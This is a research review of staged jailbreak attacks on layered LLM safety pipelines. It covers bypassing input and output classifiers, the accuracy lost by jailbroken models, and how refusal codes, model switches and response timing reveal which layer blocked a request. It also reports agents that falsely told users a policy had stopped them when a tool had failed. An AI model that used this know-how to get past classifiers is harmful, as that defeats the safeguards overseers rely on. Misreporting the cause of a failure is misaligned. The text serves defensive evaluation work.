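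The number of tries also affects comparisons between attacks. Feng and colleagues found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth. In the STACK tests on the bare model, ReNeLLM scored 76% on StrongREJECT with 200 tries, while PAP scored 65% with 40. With 40 tries, ReNeLLM could have scored anywhere from about 25%, if the questions were equally hard, to 76%, if the extra tries made no difference. Its lead over PAP may therefore come entirely from the extra tries.

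Finally, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate over many tries is meaningful only if the request or the system's behaviour changes between tries. Sending the same request 40 times to a system that always gives the same answer amounts to one try. In the STACK tests, each try used a new rewording, but the two classifier bypasses stayed the same. If a question failed because of one of the bypasses, further rewordings may not have helped. An attacker who alternated between the four combinations would probably have got more answers than one who used only the best combination.

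### Errors by the judge

A judge that sometimes mistakes a useless answer for a harmful one will overstate an attack's success, and one that misses harmful answers will understate it. If the true success rate per answer is a, the judge recognises a share h of harmful answers and wrongly counts a share w of the others, then the measured rate is on average

h × a + w × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show that a comparison of two systems can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, attackers succeed half the time against each system, and the judge correctly labels about 80% of the answers from each. Because it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%.

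The judge's mistakes inflate the success rate more when an attack gets many tries at each question. If the judge gave a top score to 1% of useless answers and graded 40 of them per question, the measured success rate would be 33% for an attack that never worked. The strict grading in the STACK tests reduces this risk. McKenzie and colleagues also removed any trace of the output classifier bypass from the answer before grading, in case it confused the judge too.

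The results suggest that the judge rarely gave a top score to an answer that didn't deserve it. Best-of-N sent 1,000 requests per question to the unguarded model, and for 75% of the StrongREJECT questions the judge didn't give any answer a top score. If it had wrongly given a top score to one answer in 1,000 on average, about 63% of the questions would have counted as successes, so its error rate on these answers must have been well below one in 1,000. Answers to a staged attack may be harder to grade because some of them drift away from the question, so its error rate there could be higher. The judge may also miss some successes, because its strict grading leaves out some answers that could help an attacker.

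### Other models and newer classifiers

Nearly all the protection in these pipelines had to come from the two classifiers, because plain PAP got top-scoring answers from the unguarded Qwen3-14B on 99% of the ClearHarm questions. A model that refused more reliably would make the last stage of the attack harder. When the researchers tried to attack commercial systems layer by layer, PAP failed on one of the main models and they needed other methods.

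Results can also differ sharply between models, even small ones. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares five kinds of attack on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. A defence that paraphrases each request before the model reads it cut attack success on Llama 3.1 8B from 45% to 5%. On Mistral 7B, the rate was 60% with the defence and 50% without it, according to a provisional, rule-based judge. The ranking of the models also depended on how the researchers judged success. The study did not test staged attacks or classifier pipelines, but its results are a reason not to assume that the 71% applies to staged attacks in general.

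Better classifiers would presumably lower the figure, and developers have released new ones since. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models, including Qwen3Guard-8B, a newer open model from Alibaba. Qwen3Guard-8B classified 85.3% of the full test set correctly, but only 33.8% of the prompts that didn't come from public datasets. The most likely explanation is that guard models learn the patterns of published attacks without learning to recognise harm in general. If so, the lower accuracy would apply to staged attacks, because their bypasses are new by construction. However, the test measured only whether guard models labelled prompts correctly, not how they performed in a pipeline.

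In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, the smallest versions of ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 did better than larger versions of the same models. The larger versions may have more room to memorise familiar test questions. McKenzie and colleagues, however, suggest larger classifiers and more varied training data as ways to make pipelines stronger.

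The STACK pipelines also lacked streaming, which some commercial pipelines have. Their output classifiers waited for the complete answer. McKenzie and colleagues expect streaming to remove some of the attacker's options, because the classifier may receive harmful text before any text meant to bypass it. But streaming could also let an attacker try to piece together a full answer from the opening text that appears before each block.

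The other missing feature is an exchange classifier. The researchers' reason for leaving it out implies that separate classifiers are harder to attack, but without a test it's unclear whether they are.

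## Whether the combined pieces interfere

A staged attack saves effort only if the bypasses still work when combined in one request. A bypass meant for one layer can cause a failure at another, for example when text added to fool a classifier makes the main model refuse or drift off topic. The combined request can also pass every layer but produce a worse answer, because the model had more to read, decode or work around. An attacker notices a refusal at once but may be unable to tell that an answer is wrong.

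### Failures at other layers

McKenzie and colleagues measured the first kind of interference by running their staged attack on the main model without classifiers. The classifier bypasses serve no purpose in that setup, so any loss compared with plain PAP is due to them. Plain PAP got top-scoring answers on 99% of the ClearHarm questions. The staged attack's rate was only slightly above the 71% it reached with the classifiers in place. Most of the drop from 99% to 71% therefore came from interference, and the classifiers stopped few of the attacks that still worked on the main model.

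Allowing 40 tries per question hides part of this interference and part of the difference between classifiers. For example, if the staged attack succeeded on 80% of the questions against the unguarded model, and all questions were equally hard, the success rate per try would have fallen from about 11% to about 4%.

McKenzie and colleagues attribute the interference to their search method, which optimised each bypass against its own layer without regard to the others. The output classifier bypass sometimes made the model's answer less helpful or less relevant. Part of the reason may be that an output classifier also passes harmless answers, so a search that checks only whether the answer passes can't tell whether the bypass got a harmful answer past the classifier or distracted the model into giving a harmless one. The researchers did guard against one conflict by counting an output classifier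 bypass as a failure if it caused the input classifier to block the request.

The four combinations the researchers ran end to end had different success rates, even though every piece had worked against its own layer. In the transferred attack, the results also depended on how the pieces were arranged within the request, which the researchers attributed to some arrangements distracting the model less. An attacker can't predict how well a combination will work from tests of its parts and has to test it on the whole pipeline or a substitute.

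The pieces can also work well together. When McKenzie and colleagues reworded their plainly harmful example question with PAP alone, the model complied, but both classifiers gave scores above 0.99. When they combined all the pieces, the scores were 0.014 and 0.002, both below the thresholds, and the model still answered.

Cunningham and colleagues describe attacks on Anthropic's earlier classifiers in which the method used to evade the input classifier could expose the attack to a later one. Some attackers got past the input classifier by splitting a harmful question into parts and scattering them through harmless text. The model then had to reassemble the question, and the way it did so often resembled the ciphers that Anthropic trains its input classifiers to block. An exchange classifier can catch this while the model answers.

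### Combining bypasses for the same layer

Two other studies combined bypasses that all target the main model. In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) took 12 simple ways of altering a request, such as translating it or presenting it as fiction, and applied them in pairs. Because the order can matter, they tried all 132 ordered pairs on 520 harmful requests with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeepSeek. A pair passed their test if both alterations remained in the final request and the pair succeeded more often than either alteration alone.

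Most pairs of alterations failed. In some, the second alteration undid the first or the two were structurally incompatible. In others, the combination worked less well than one of its parts alone. A few pairs did better than either part alone, but which ones did depended on the model.

This test is stricter than the one a staged attack has to meet. If one alteration works 30% of the time, the other 10% and the pair 30%, the pair fails the test of Bugnot and colleagues because the second alteration added nothing. But if the second alteration were there to fool a classifier, an unchanged 30% against the model would be what a staged attacker wants. The high failure rate therefore shows that combining alterations at random seldom strengthens an attack on the model, but it is weaker evidence of how often a piece meant for a classifier would weaken one.

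*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), which introduced the random garbling attack used in the STACK tests, reports that adding a fixed piece of text to the garbled requests raised success rates across models and types of input. The researchers tried this to reduce the number of samples the attack needed. They chose the text for its effect on the target model across many different requests, whereas Bugnot and colleagues paired every alteration with every other. An attacker who selects pieces carefully can expect less interference than one who combines them indiscriminately.

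### The jailbreak tax

The second kind of interference is hard to measure on harmful questions. Few people can judge whether instructions for a weapon would work, and outside researchers usually can't compare the answer with one from the same model without its safety training. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse questions on mathematics or biology, then jailbroke the models and checked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to mention dangerous subjects, so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse most of them.

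They called the resulting loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax. If B is the share of questions that the original model gets right, and J is the share that the jailbroken model gets right among those it answers, the tax is

(B − J) / B.

Refusals don't count towards J, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers and not how often the jailbreak works.

The eight attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested reduced accuracy by very different amounts, from almost nothing to 92%. A simple instruction that cancelled the ban on a subject restored the model's full accuracy, so getting past a refusal doesn't have to reduce accuracy. How often an attack got an answer was not clearly linked to how much accuracy the model lost. On the reworded problems, two attacks got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, and accuracy losses across attacks reached 26%.

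Cunningham and colleagues applied the same idea to two attacks that disguised both the request and the answer, as an attacker facing two classifiers might. They tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other, relative losses of 56% and 34%. The first attack left the model only a little above the roughly 25% it would score by guessing among the four options. Cunningham and colleagues worried about the gap between the two attacks, because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy even less.

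### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on Claude models

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, give the most detailed measurements so far. The team, at Anthropic, collected 28 jailbreaks from published research, the company's bug bounty programme and expert testers at the British and American government AI institutes. Nineteen use a cipher, and the other nine use methods such as role play or added text. The researchers applied the jailbreaks to harmless multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond and four biology benchmarks.

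The experiments covered five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, with a second run of Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort. Each jailbreak was tested with ten ways of asking for the answer, such as telling the model to reason step by step or to decode the question first, and the best result was kept, as it was for the baseline. This gives a more realistic estimate than a single format would, because a determined attacker would also look for the best way to ask.

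Their measure is relative degradation, the share of the baseline accuracy that the jailbreak removes:

relative degradation = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it).

On GPQA Diamond, Haiku 4.5 answered 64.6% of questions correctly without a jailbreak and 39.1% on average with one, a relative degradation of 1 − 39.1/64.6, or 39%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.3%, a relative degradation of 6%. Unlike Nikolić and colleagues, the team counts every question, so an unanswered question lowers the jailbroken model's score as much as a wrong answer does.

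The table gives the relative degradation for each model and benchmark, calculated from the average accuracies that Zhu and colleagues report. The benchmarks are in order of how much reasoning they need, from least to most.

| Model | WMDP Bio | ProtocolQA | VCT Text | CloningScenarios | GPQA Diamond | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 30% | 32% | 31% | 39% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 14% | 18% | 34% | 30% | 27% | 24.3% |
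| Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 11% | 21% | 27% | 24% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7% | 6% | 11% | 17% | 18% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6% | 4% | 12% | 17% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 2% | 0% | 6% | 25% | 6% | 7.7% |

The mean loss falls steadily, from 33.1% for the weakest model to 7.7% for the strongest, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Nearly two-thirds of that 7.7% comes from CloningScenarios, a set of problems about planning DNA cloning. Without it, the mean would be 3.5%. CloningScenarios seems to be very small, since all its baseline scores correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 33. Its high relative loss partly reflects a much better baseline, which rose from 75.8% to 97.0% with maximum effort. Accuracy with a jailbreak rose too, from 62.7% to 73.2%, so an attacker was better off despite the larger percentage loss.

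Random guessing makes the losses look smaller than they are, especially for weak models. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing alone would get about a quarter of them right. If only accuracy above 25% is counted, Haiku 4.5 fell from 39.6 points to 14.1, a loss of 64%, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort lost about 8%. The gap between weak and strong models is probably wider than it looks in the table.

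Stronger models lose less performance mainly because they can decode the disguised questions. Zhu and colleagues audited GPQA transcripts from three of the models and found that decoding a question successfully correlated strongly with answering it correctly (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that defeated Haiku 4.5. Jailbreaks without ciphers also reduced Haiku 4.5's performance considerably, but losses dropped sharply with Sonnet 4 and then stayed below 10% in most cases.

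By contrast, Nikolić and colleagues found that the tax for most attacks was about the same across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two studies used different kinds of attack, which may explain the disagreement. The attacks with the highest taxes in the Nikolić study used a second language model to rewrite the request, and if the rewriting loses or obscures part of the question, a better target model can't restore it. The jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues used follow fixed templates and ciphers, which keep the whole question for any model able to decode it. But Nikolić and colleagues had instructed some of their rewriting models to leave the question unchanged, and the tax was still high, so missing information can't be the full explanation.

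This difference matters for staged attacks because the one in the STACK tests uses rewording to get past the main model. Its loss of quality might shrink less on stronger models than the table suggests.

### Added text and reasoning

Zhu and colleagues used the number of tokens that a jailbreak adds to the request as a rough measure of its complexity. Longer additions went with larger losses, with a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 means that the jailbreaks rank identically by length and by loss and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.85 on GPQA Diamond and 0.41 on CloningScenarios, where the median jailbreak already added nearly 16,000 tokens. Once the researchers controlled for length, how unusual the text was, as measured by a language model, made no clear difference.

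This could be a problem for staged attackers, since every extra bypass makes the request longer. But the model may be able to ignore a classifier bypass that leaves the question in plain words, whereas it has to work through all of a long cipher, which encodes the question itself. The correlation was also present among the nine jailbreaks without ciphers (0.72), so length probably isn't just a sign of a cipher, though nine is a small sample.

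Jailbreaks tended to reduce accuracy more on questions that need reasoning than on questions that test memory. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much each benchmark depends on reasoning by comparing each model's accuracy, without a jailbreak, when it answered at once and when it could reason first. Reasoning added 1 percentage point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Across all models, the average loss from jailbreaks was 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. Decoding a request may take up capacity that the model needs for the problem, and small early mistakes may then spoil later steps. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they call the pattern suggestive because it rests on only five benchmarks. The pattern is also weaker for the strongest model, which lost no more on GPQA Diamond than on VCT Text, a test of virology knowledge that gains much less from reasoning.

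### Better evasion without worse answers

Zhu and colleagues found that the prefixes (pieces of text placed before a request) that best fooled a classifier did not tend to do more damage to the model's answers. Across 135 prefixes generated with an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, there was practically no correlation between a prefix's classifier score and how much it reduced the model's accuracy (r = −0.07). The test covered one model, Sonnet 4.5, and one benchmark, GPQA Diamond. Only six prefixes brought the classifier's score below 0.7, so the evidence is weakest for the most effective ones.

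The prefixes reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by just 2% across all five benchmarks. The researchers suspect the loss is small because the prefix influences the classifier but leaves the question unchanged, so the model can ignore the prefix and answer.

In the STACK tests, the model could not simply ignore the output classifier bypass, because it had to include the bypass in its answer. An exchange classifier also reads the request, so the attacker may not need the model to repeat the bypass. The pieces of an attack may therefore interfere with each other more in a pipeline with separate input and output classifiers than in one with a single exchange classifier, even if the exchange classifier is harder to fool.

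### Tasks with many steps

Interference seems to do more harm on long tasks. Zhu and colleagues ran a preliminary test on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusal training. The model worked as a research agent on open-ended biology tasks, using tools and delegating parts of the work to copies of itself. Its average score was 58.6% without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks reduced this by 40% on average. On the single-question benchmarks, Opus 4.6 had lost 4% to 17%, or up to 25% at maximum effort.

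Small losses can compound over many steps. If a jailbreak lowered the chance of getting each step right by 2%, the chance of completing a task that needed 20 correct steps in a row would fall by about a third.

Losses from individual jailbreaks in this test ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. Boundary Point Jailbreaking had caused almost no loss on single questions but caused a much larger one here. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the prefill, a piece of text supplied as the start of the model's answer, which overrode the task instructions, rather than to the prefix. Overriding the instructions is closer to the first kind of interference than to a general loss of ability. They think an attacker targeting an agent would probably optimise the prefill for that setting.

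The 40% figure could be too high or too low. The researchers wanted the agent to use the cipher throughout, because a monitor would notice plain text, but it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the jailbreak. The loss might be larger if the agent always used the cipher, or smaller if an attacker spent more time adapting the jailbreaks. Each condition had only 30 tasks, and Nikolić and colleagues mention that earlier work with AgentHarm, a benchmark of tasks for agents, found little loss, though with a single jailbreak.

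### Whether a defender can count on it

Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on jailbreaks causing a meaningful loss of capability when making a safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough to release. Their company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the safety of its models, and it chose the models, jailbreaks and questions. But the conclusion is inconvenient for Anthropic, which could otherwise have argued that its safeguards worsen the answers given to anyone who gets past them. A more serious limitation is that the study tested only Claude models, so the trend may not be as strong in other model families.

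The questions are also only stand-ins for harmful requests. Choosing the right option in a biology test is easier than writing a procedure that works, and a model that has half understood a disguised question can sometimes recover by reading the options. In the two-turn formats, the researchers sent the options in plain text after the model had reasoned about the disguised question, but an attacker with a harmful question would have to disguise the options too. Harmless questions also give the model little reason to refuse, so these tests can't measure how often a classifier bypass would trigger the model's safety training. For these reasons, the losses in a real attack could be larger than those in the table.

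Few if any of the 28 jailbreaks are staged attacks in the strict sense. Several combine different methods, including seven that pair an encoding with a disguised answer, but the catalogue does not record whether anyone developed the parts against separate layers. The STACK tests use a staged attack and harmful questions, but on a 14-billion-parameter model that may be easier to distract than a leading commercial one. Nobody has published a measurement of how much a full staged attack lowers the quality of a leading model's answers.

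The average over the 28 jailbreaks is also the wrong figure for a defender to rely on, because an attacker doesn't choose a jailbreak at random and may find or build one that reduces the model's accuracy very little. Most of the 28 got almost nothing past Anthropic's current classifier when Zhu and colleagues tried them on 25 harmful biology requests. Of those that did get through, some complicated ciphers reduced accuracy by about a third. Another jailbreak evaded the classifier 84% of the time on two of the three models tested and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%, while the Boundary Point prefixes reduced it by less than 5%.

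Even the average loss would not have made the strongest model safe by Anthropic's standard. With a jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort scored higher on all five benchmarks than Sonnet 4.5 without one, and Anthropic considers Sonnet 4.5 capable enough to need classifiers. A developer could still find that interference protects against a particular kind of misuse, most plausibly a long task carried out by an agent. To rely on that protection, the developer would have to test the specific model, task and attack together, and repeat the tests whenever the model improved or someone found a less disruptive bypass.

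## What a blocked request discloses

In the invented example, a staged attacker needs about 170 tries instead of 100,000, but only if the attacker can tell from each failure which layer blocked the request. Providers disclose some of this information deliberately, in codes and messages written for customers. The rest leaks through side effects, such as how quickly a refusal arrives. Withholding the information is difficult because customers, people blocked by mistake and auditors also use it.

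### Codes, categories and unfinished answers

The clearest signal of a block is a documented code. Anthropic's service, for example, returns one that distinguishes a classifier's block from the model's own refusals. For its recent models, Anthropic also names the policy area that triggered the classifier. If the answer was streaming, it sends an explanation too.

Anthropic used to disclose less. *串流拒絕*, an older Chinese version of its streaming guide, shows the same code without a category or explanation and tells developers to write their own message for the user. The change fits a wider effort to make refusals easier for software to handle. Anthropic's agent documentation notes that developers once had to turn on partial streaming and search the stream for refusals, but can now check one field. An attacker's software can also detect refusals by checking that field.

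An answer that breaks off, like the one in Anthropic's example that stops after "Hello", suggests that a classifier was checking the output. If it was an exchange classifier, the break shows when the score crossed the threshold, but not whether the score came mainly from the request or the answer.

Usage figures can also disclose roughly where a request stopped, even if the user sees no text. According to the older guide, a refused response still includes these figures, and the customer pays for output up to the point of refusal. If the figures show no output, the block came before the answer began. Removing the code alone would therefore not hide where the request stopped.

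### Refusals and model switches in test runs

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) records what these signals look like to an ordinary customer. The researchers were studying how security restrictions, such as limited network access, affect coding agents. They ran 12 agents on 89 tasks, three times at each of three levels of restriction, for 9,612 runs. Safety checks at OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted 98 of these runs and ended 73. The table summarises the five messages the researchers saw.

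| What the message mentioned | Model | Runs with the message | Runs it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| A possible cybersecurity risk, with a pointer to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme | GPT-5.6 Sol | 43 | 18 |
| A cybersecurity topic, with a pointer to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Claude Opus 5 | 38 | 38 |
| An apparent violation of the usage policy | Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 9 |
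| Fable 5's own safeguards | Claude Fable 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Restrictions on harmful cyber content | Claude Opus 5 | 1 | 1 |

Most of these messages name the subject, and the one from Fable 5 states that its safeguards flagged the message. The usage-policy message is vaguer. None of them shows whether the request or the answer caused the block, at least in the shortened form that Davidovich and colleagues print.

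OpenAI's message appeared in 43 runs, but the agent finished 25 of them because the company's coding tool reconnected and tried again. Of those 25 runs, 23 passed. The flags also varied between repeated runs of the same task. A single block is therefore only weak evidence of how the provider's checks would treat a similar request.

Claude Fable 5 usually produced no message when its classifiers flagged a request, because Anthropic's default is to have Claude Opus 4.8 answer instead, and Davidovich and colleagues kept this setting. Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of the requests meant for Fable 5. At least one switch occurred in 27.6% of the Fable 5 runs, compared with the 20.9% that Anthropic reports for the same benchmark. Opus 4.8 answered every request in 12.9% of runs.

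The agent noticed nothing unusual when the model changed, but the gateway that carried the researchers' requests recorded which model answered each one. Anyone who can see that record can therefore tell from a switch of model that a request was flagged, even though the user gets a useful answer. The second model can still refuse. On one protein-design task, the run ended in a refusal when Opus 4.8 was already answering every request.

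### Wording and delay

If a service gives no code, the wording of a refusal may still suggest where it came from. A classifier can't write text, so the pipeline typically returns a fixed message when it blocks a request, while the main model writes each refusal afresh. But models can also repeat themselves. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, includes 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason, and 72% of them were identical. It also reports that newer models vary their wording more and explain themselves more often. A fixed message is therefore probably easier to recognize now.

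The reason given in a refusal isn't always reliable either. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) tested agents whose tools failed without an error message. In rare cases, the agent told the user that a policy prevented the action, although no such policy existed. A refusal that mentions a safety rule may therefore result from a tool failure rather than a classifier.

The delay before a block can indicate which classifier caused it, because the input and output classifiers act at different times. An input classifier runs before the main model starts, and *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) puts the average time for guard models such as Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and ShieldGemma at roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds. If the main model writes 50 tokens a second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds. A block from the input classifier could then arrive in under a second, while one from an output classifier that waits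 for the whole answer would take more than ten seconds.

An input block is harder to tell from a refusal by the model, because a 20-token refusal takes only 0.4 seconds to write at the same speed. Ordinary variation in response times can hide a gap this small. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a guard for AI agents, reports that at least 90% of checks took less than 100 milliseconds at every load tested, but the slowest 1% took longer than that once traffic reached 30 requests a second. Network delays add more variation.

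Timing leaks are a familiar problem in computer security. McKenzie and colleagues cite Brumley and Boneh's *Remote timing attacks are practical* (2003), which concerned secrets that a server gives away through its response times. More direct evidence on guarded pipelines comes from Hackett and Garraghan (2026), in *Behind the Refusal*. Without any prior knowledge of the system, they used web responses, wording and timing to tell guard blocks from model refusals, with an average F1 score of 98%. (An F1 score combines the share of blocks found with the share of apparent blocks that were real, and 100% is perfect.)

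This result suggests that a provider would gain little by removing only its refusal codes. But the 98% score is for distinguishing a guard from the model. A staged attacker facing separate input and output classifiers also needs to know which of the two acted, and the score doesn't measure that.

### Crediting the right layer

People who evaluate safeguards also need to know where refusals come from. Someone who ran Fable 5 in the tests above without checking the gateway's record would credit Fable 5 with work that Opus 4.8 had done. An evaluator can make the same mistake when a guard and a model both refuse requests, by crediting all the refusals to the guard.

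Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how large this mistake can be. They define the guard's share of a pipeline's refusals as

guard's share = guard blocks / (guard blocks + model refusals).

The two counts can't overlap in their pipelines, because the model never receives a request that the guard has blocked.

In one test, the researchers put the guard WildGuard in front of InternVL3-8B, an open-weight model that accepts text and images. They sent the pipeline 100 harmful requests disguised with a published attack. WildGuard blocked 28, and the model refused 34 of the remaining 72. WildGuard was therefore responsible for 45% of the 62 refusals, and crediting it with all of them would overstate its contribution by a factor of more than two.

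Even the 28 blocks overstate how much harm WildGuard prevented, because some of those requests would have failed anyway. The attack succeeded on 57% of requests without the guard and 48% with it, so the guard prevented about nine harmful answers per 100 requests. Across the two models and two disguises that the researchers tested, the reduction ranged from 9 to 20 percentage points and was statistically significant in three of the four cases. (The 48 successes exceed the 38 requests that neither layer refused because the researchers judged harm and refusal separately, and the two judgements sometimes conflicted.)

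The guard's share depended heavily on what it could read. When the harmful text was in an image, which WildGuard can't process, its share fell to 0%. When WildGuard received the original requests without the disguise, it blocked 98 of 100 and its share rose to 99%. A deployed guard would never see the original requests, since it receives only what the attacker sends. An ordinary table of results would describe all three tests the same way.

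The test code that Zhang and colleagues examined often has no clear way to separate the text an attacker sends from the original request, so an evaluator can easily give the guard the wrong one. For this reason, they don't attribute the 99% to simple carelessness. They found the same risk in other researchers' code, but found no other published results that were inflated by it.

The guard's share of refusals doesn't measure how safe a pipeline is, since a model that refuses reliably can make up for a guard that blocks nothing. With harmful text in images, InternVL3-8B and a text-only guard refused 91 of 100 requests, none of them because of the guard. With a guard that could read images, the pipeline looks only slightly safer. It refused all 100 requests, and the guard produced 99 of those refusals.

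The difference is obvious with Pixtral-12B, which readily answered the same kind of request. Attacks on it succeeded 60% of the time without a guard, 59% to 61% with text-only guards, and 2% with the guard that could read images. A developer who knew only the total number of refusals could replace the model and lose nearly all the protection without changing the guard.

An evaluator who runs the pipeline can count guard blocks simply by searching the stored responses for the guard's fixed message. An outsider has to infer them from indirect signals, as Hackett and Garraghan did. Evaluators can therefore publish separate counts of guard blocks and model refusals for their own tests without the provider telling every user which of the two stopped a request.

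### Making refusals look alike

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making refusals similar whichever layer blocked the request. When a classifier blocks a request, for example, the provider could prompt the main model to write a refusal instead of showing a fixed message. To remove differences in delay, the pipeline could run every request through all its stages, even if an early one flags it, and discard any answer it isn't going to return.

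Having the main model answer blocked requests too would add little computation when few requests are blocked. If the input classifier blocks 2% of traffic, the main model answers 98,000 of every 100,000 requests. Answering the other 2,000 would increase the computation used to generate answers by 2,000/98,000, or about 2%, assuming answers of average length. The output classifier would also have to check those answers. If the input classifier blocked 8% of traffic, as in the earlier illustration of a strict pipeline, the increase would be 8.7%. At the 0.05% refusal rate in Anthropic's trial, it would be negligible.

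These figures assume normal traffic. Someone searching for a bypass sends mostly requests that the input classifier blocks, and the provider would now have to generate a full answer to each of these instead of running only a quick check. An attacker could also send obviously harmful requests to use up computing power. Charging for blocked requests would discourage this, but customers blocked by mistake would then pay for answers they never saw.

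Running the later stages after an input block may not hide the difference in delay. A full answer takes longer to write than a short refusal, so the wait before a blocked response could show whether the model had complied or refused. An input block currently reveals nothing about how the model would have handled the request, so in this respect running the later stages could make matters worse.

To avoid the problem, a provider could send every refusal after the same delay, long enough to cover the longest answer that the output classifier might block. It would not need to generate the hidden answer, because waiting would look the same from outside. People whose requests are refused would wait longer to learn that they need to try something else. Random delays would be less effective, since an attacker can average over many requests, though those requests give the provider more chances to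 notice the account.

Streaming is probably a larger obstacle for most providers than a 2% increase in computing. The remedies work best if the pipeline holds back the whole answer until every check has finished. A service that shows text as the model writes it can't hide that an answer broke off unless it delays every answer, including the harmless ones that make up nearly all its traffic. At 50 tokens a second, a user would wait 20 seconds for a 1,000-token answer that they could otherwise start reading almost at once.

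A streaming service could still make input blocks look like refusals by the model. In the invented example, an attacker who can recognise only output blocks needs about 5,020 tries, which is 30 times as many as with full information but far fewer than 100,000.

Agents that use tools are harder to handle, because a pipeline can discard unseen text but can't undo a sent email or a deleted file. After an early block, the provider would have to simulate the agent's later actions, or stop the run and accept that the timing discloses something about the block.

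Uniform refusals also do little against an attacker who develops bypasses on a substitute pipeline and only needs to know whether the target answered. McKenzie and colleagues consider this kind of attack harder to prevent.

### What developers, blocked users and auditors need

Uniform refusals would cause problems for developers if the provider made every classifier block look like ordinary text from the model, because an application would treat the block as an answer. Anthropic warns in the older guide that refusals will continue after a classifier block unless the developer removes or rewrites the refused turn. An application that couldn't recognise the block would leave the turn in place, and the user's later questions would fail too. It would also have no signal to send the request to another model, which Anthropic says usually produces an answer.

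Providers could avoid much of this by labelling the model's own refusals in the same way as classifier blocks. Both could carry the same code and, where possible, a policy area, but nothing to show which layer refused the request. Developers would still know that a request had failed and roughly why. The provider would need a reliable way to detect refusals in the model's text, because any it missed would be recognisable as the model's own. It would also have to make the usage figures uniform.

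People blocked by mistake need to know how to get their work done. Davidovich and colleagues tested agents on benchmark tasks, some of them in computer security. Safety checks ended 73 runs, of which 70 counted as failures, and 51 of those failures were on tasks the researchers had shown to be solvable under the strictest restrictions. The effect on overall scores was small. In the tests without added restrictions, interventions caused 1.3% of runs by the five affected agents to fail, and no agent lost more than 2.2 percentage points. But the blocks were concentrated on 16 of the 89 tasks, so someone who regularly does that sort of work would be blocked far more often than average.

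A refusal is most useful to these users when it identifies the subject that triggered it and points them to an access programme. OpenAI gives organisations enrolled in Trusted Access for Cyber a more permissive service for verified security work. The researchers' organisation was not enrolled, and they learned where to apply from the refusal message. A uniform refusal could include the same pointer without revealing which layer blocked the request. An attacker would still learn which subject to disguise, but that is usually obvious from the request.

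Auditors need to know which layer acted, but they can get this from internal records. The system in *Persona Guardrail* logs the guard's decision, the policy version, the time taken and the final outcome for every interaction, and leaves the text of requests and answers out of its routine metrics. If a provider adopted uniform wording, evaluators would need records like these because they could no longer find guard blocks by searching responses for a fixed message.

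If the pipeline also ran its later stages after an early block, it could record how each layer handled the same request. Auditors could then directly measure how often the layers fail together, which they can't do when the first block ends the process.

Records of decisions don't show whether the decisions were right. *Persona Guardrail* warns against treating the share of requests blocked as an error rate, since estimating errors requires examples whose correct label is known. Privacy rules can make such examples hard to obtain from real traffic. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner and Akpinar, 2026) studied cases where neither people nor models may read users' requests. It trained a separate model on labelled examples from elsewhere to predict whether a guard's decisions were correct. For the three guards tested, an auditor willing to accept errors in 15% of the decisions kept could keep only 37.5%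 to 52% of a guard's decisions, and the rest would be too uncertain to use.

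## Evidence from deployed systems

Commercial pipelines are harder to study than ones researchers build themselves, because a company can change its classifiers at any time, ban an attacker's account and keep the design secret. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from companies testing their own safeguards, or from outsiders who had the companies' help.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have one of the longest public records. To train the first versions, Sharma and colleagues used a "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse. This model wrote requests on the permitted and forbidden topics in their constitution, along with harmless and harmful answers. The team translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model devise new attacks from descriptions of old ones. Contractors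 supplied harmless requests, which helped the classifiers learn what to let through. To cover a new danger, the team can edit the constitution and generate new training data.

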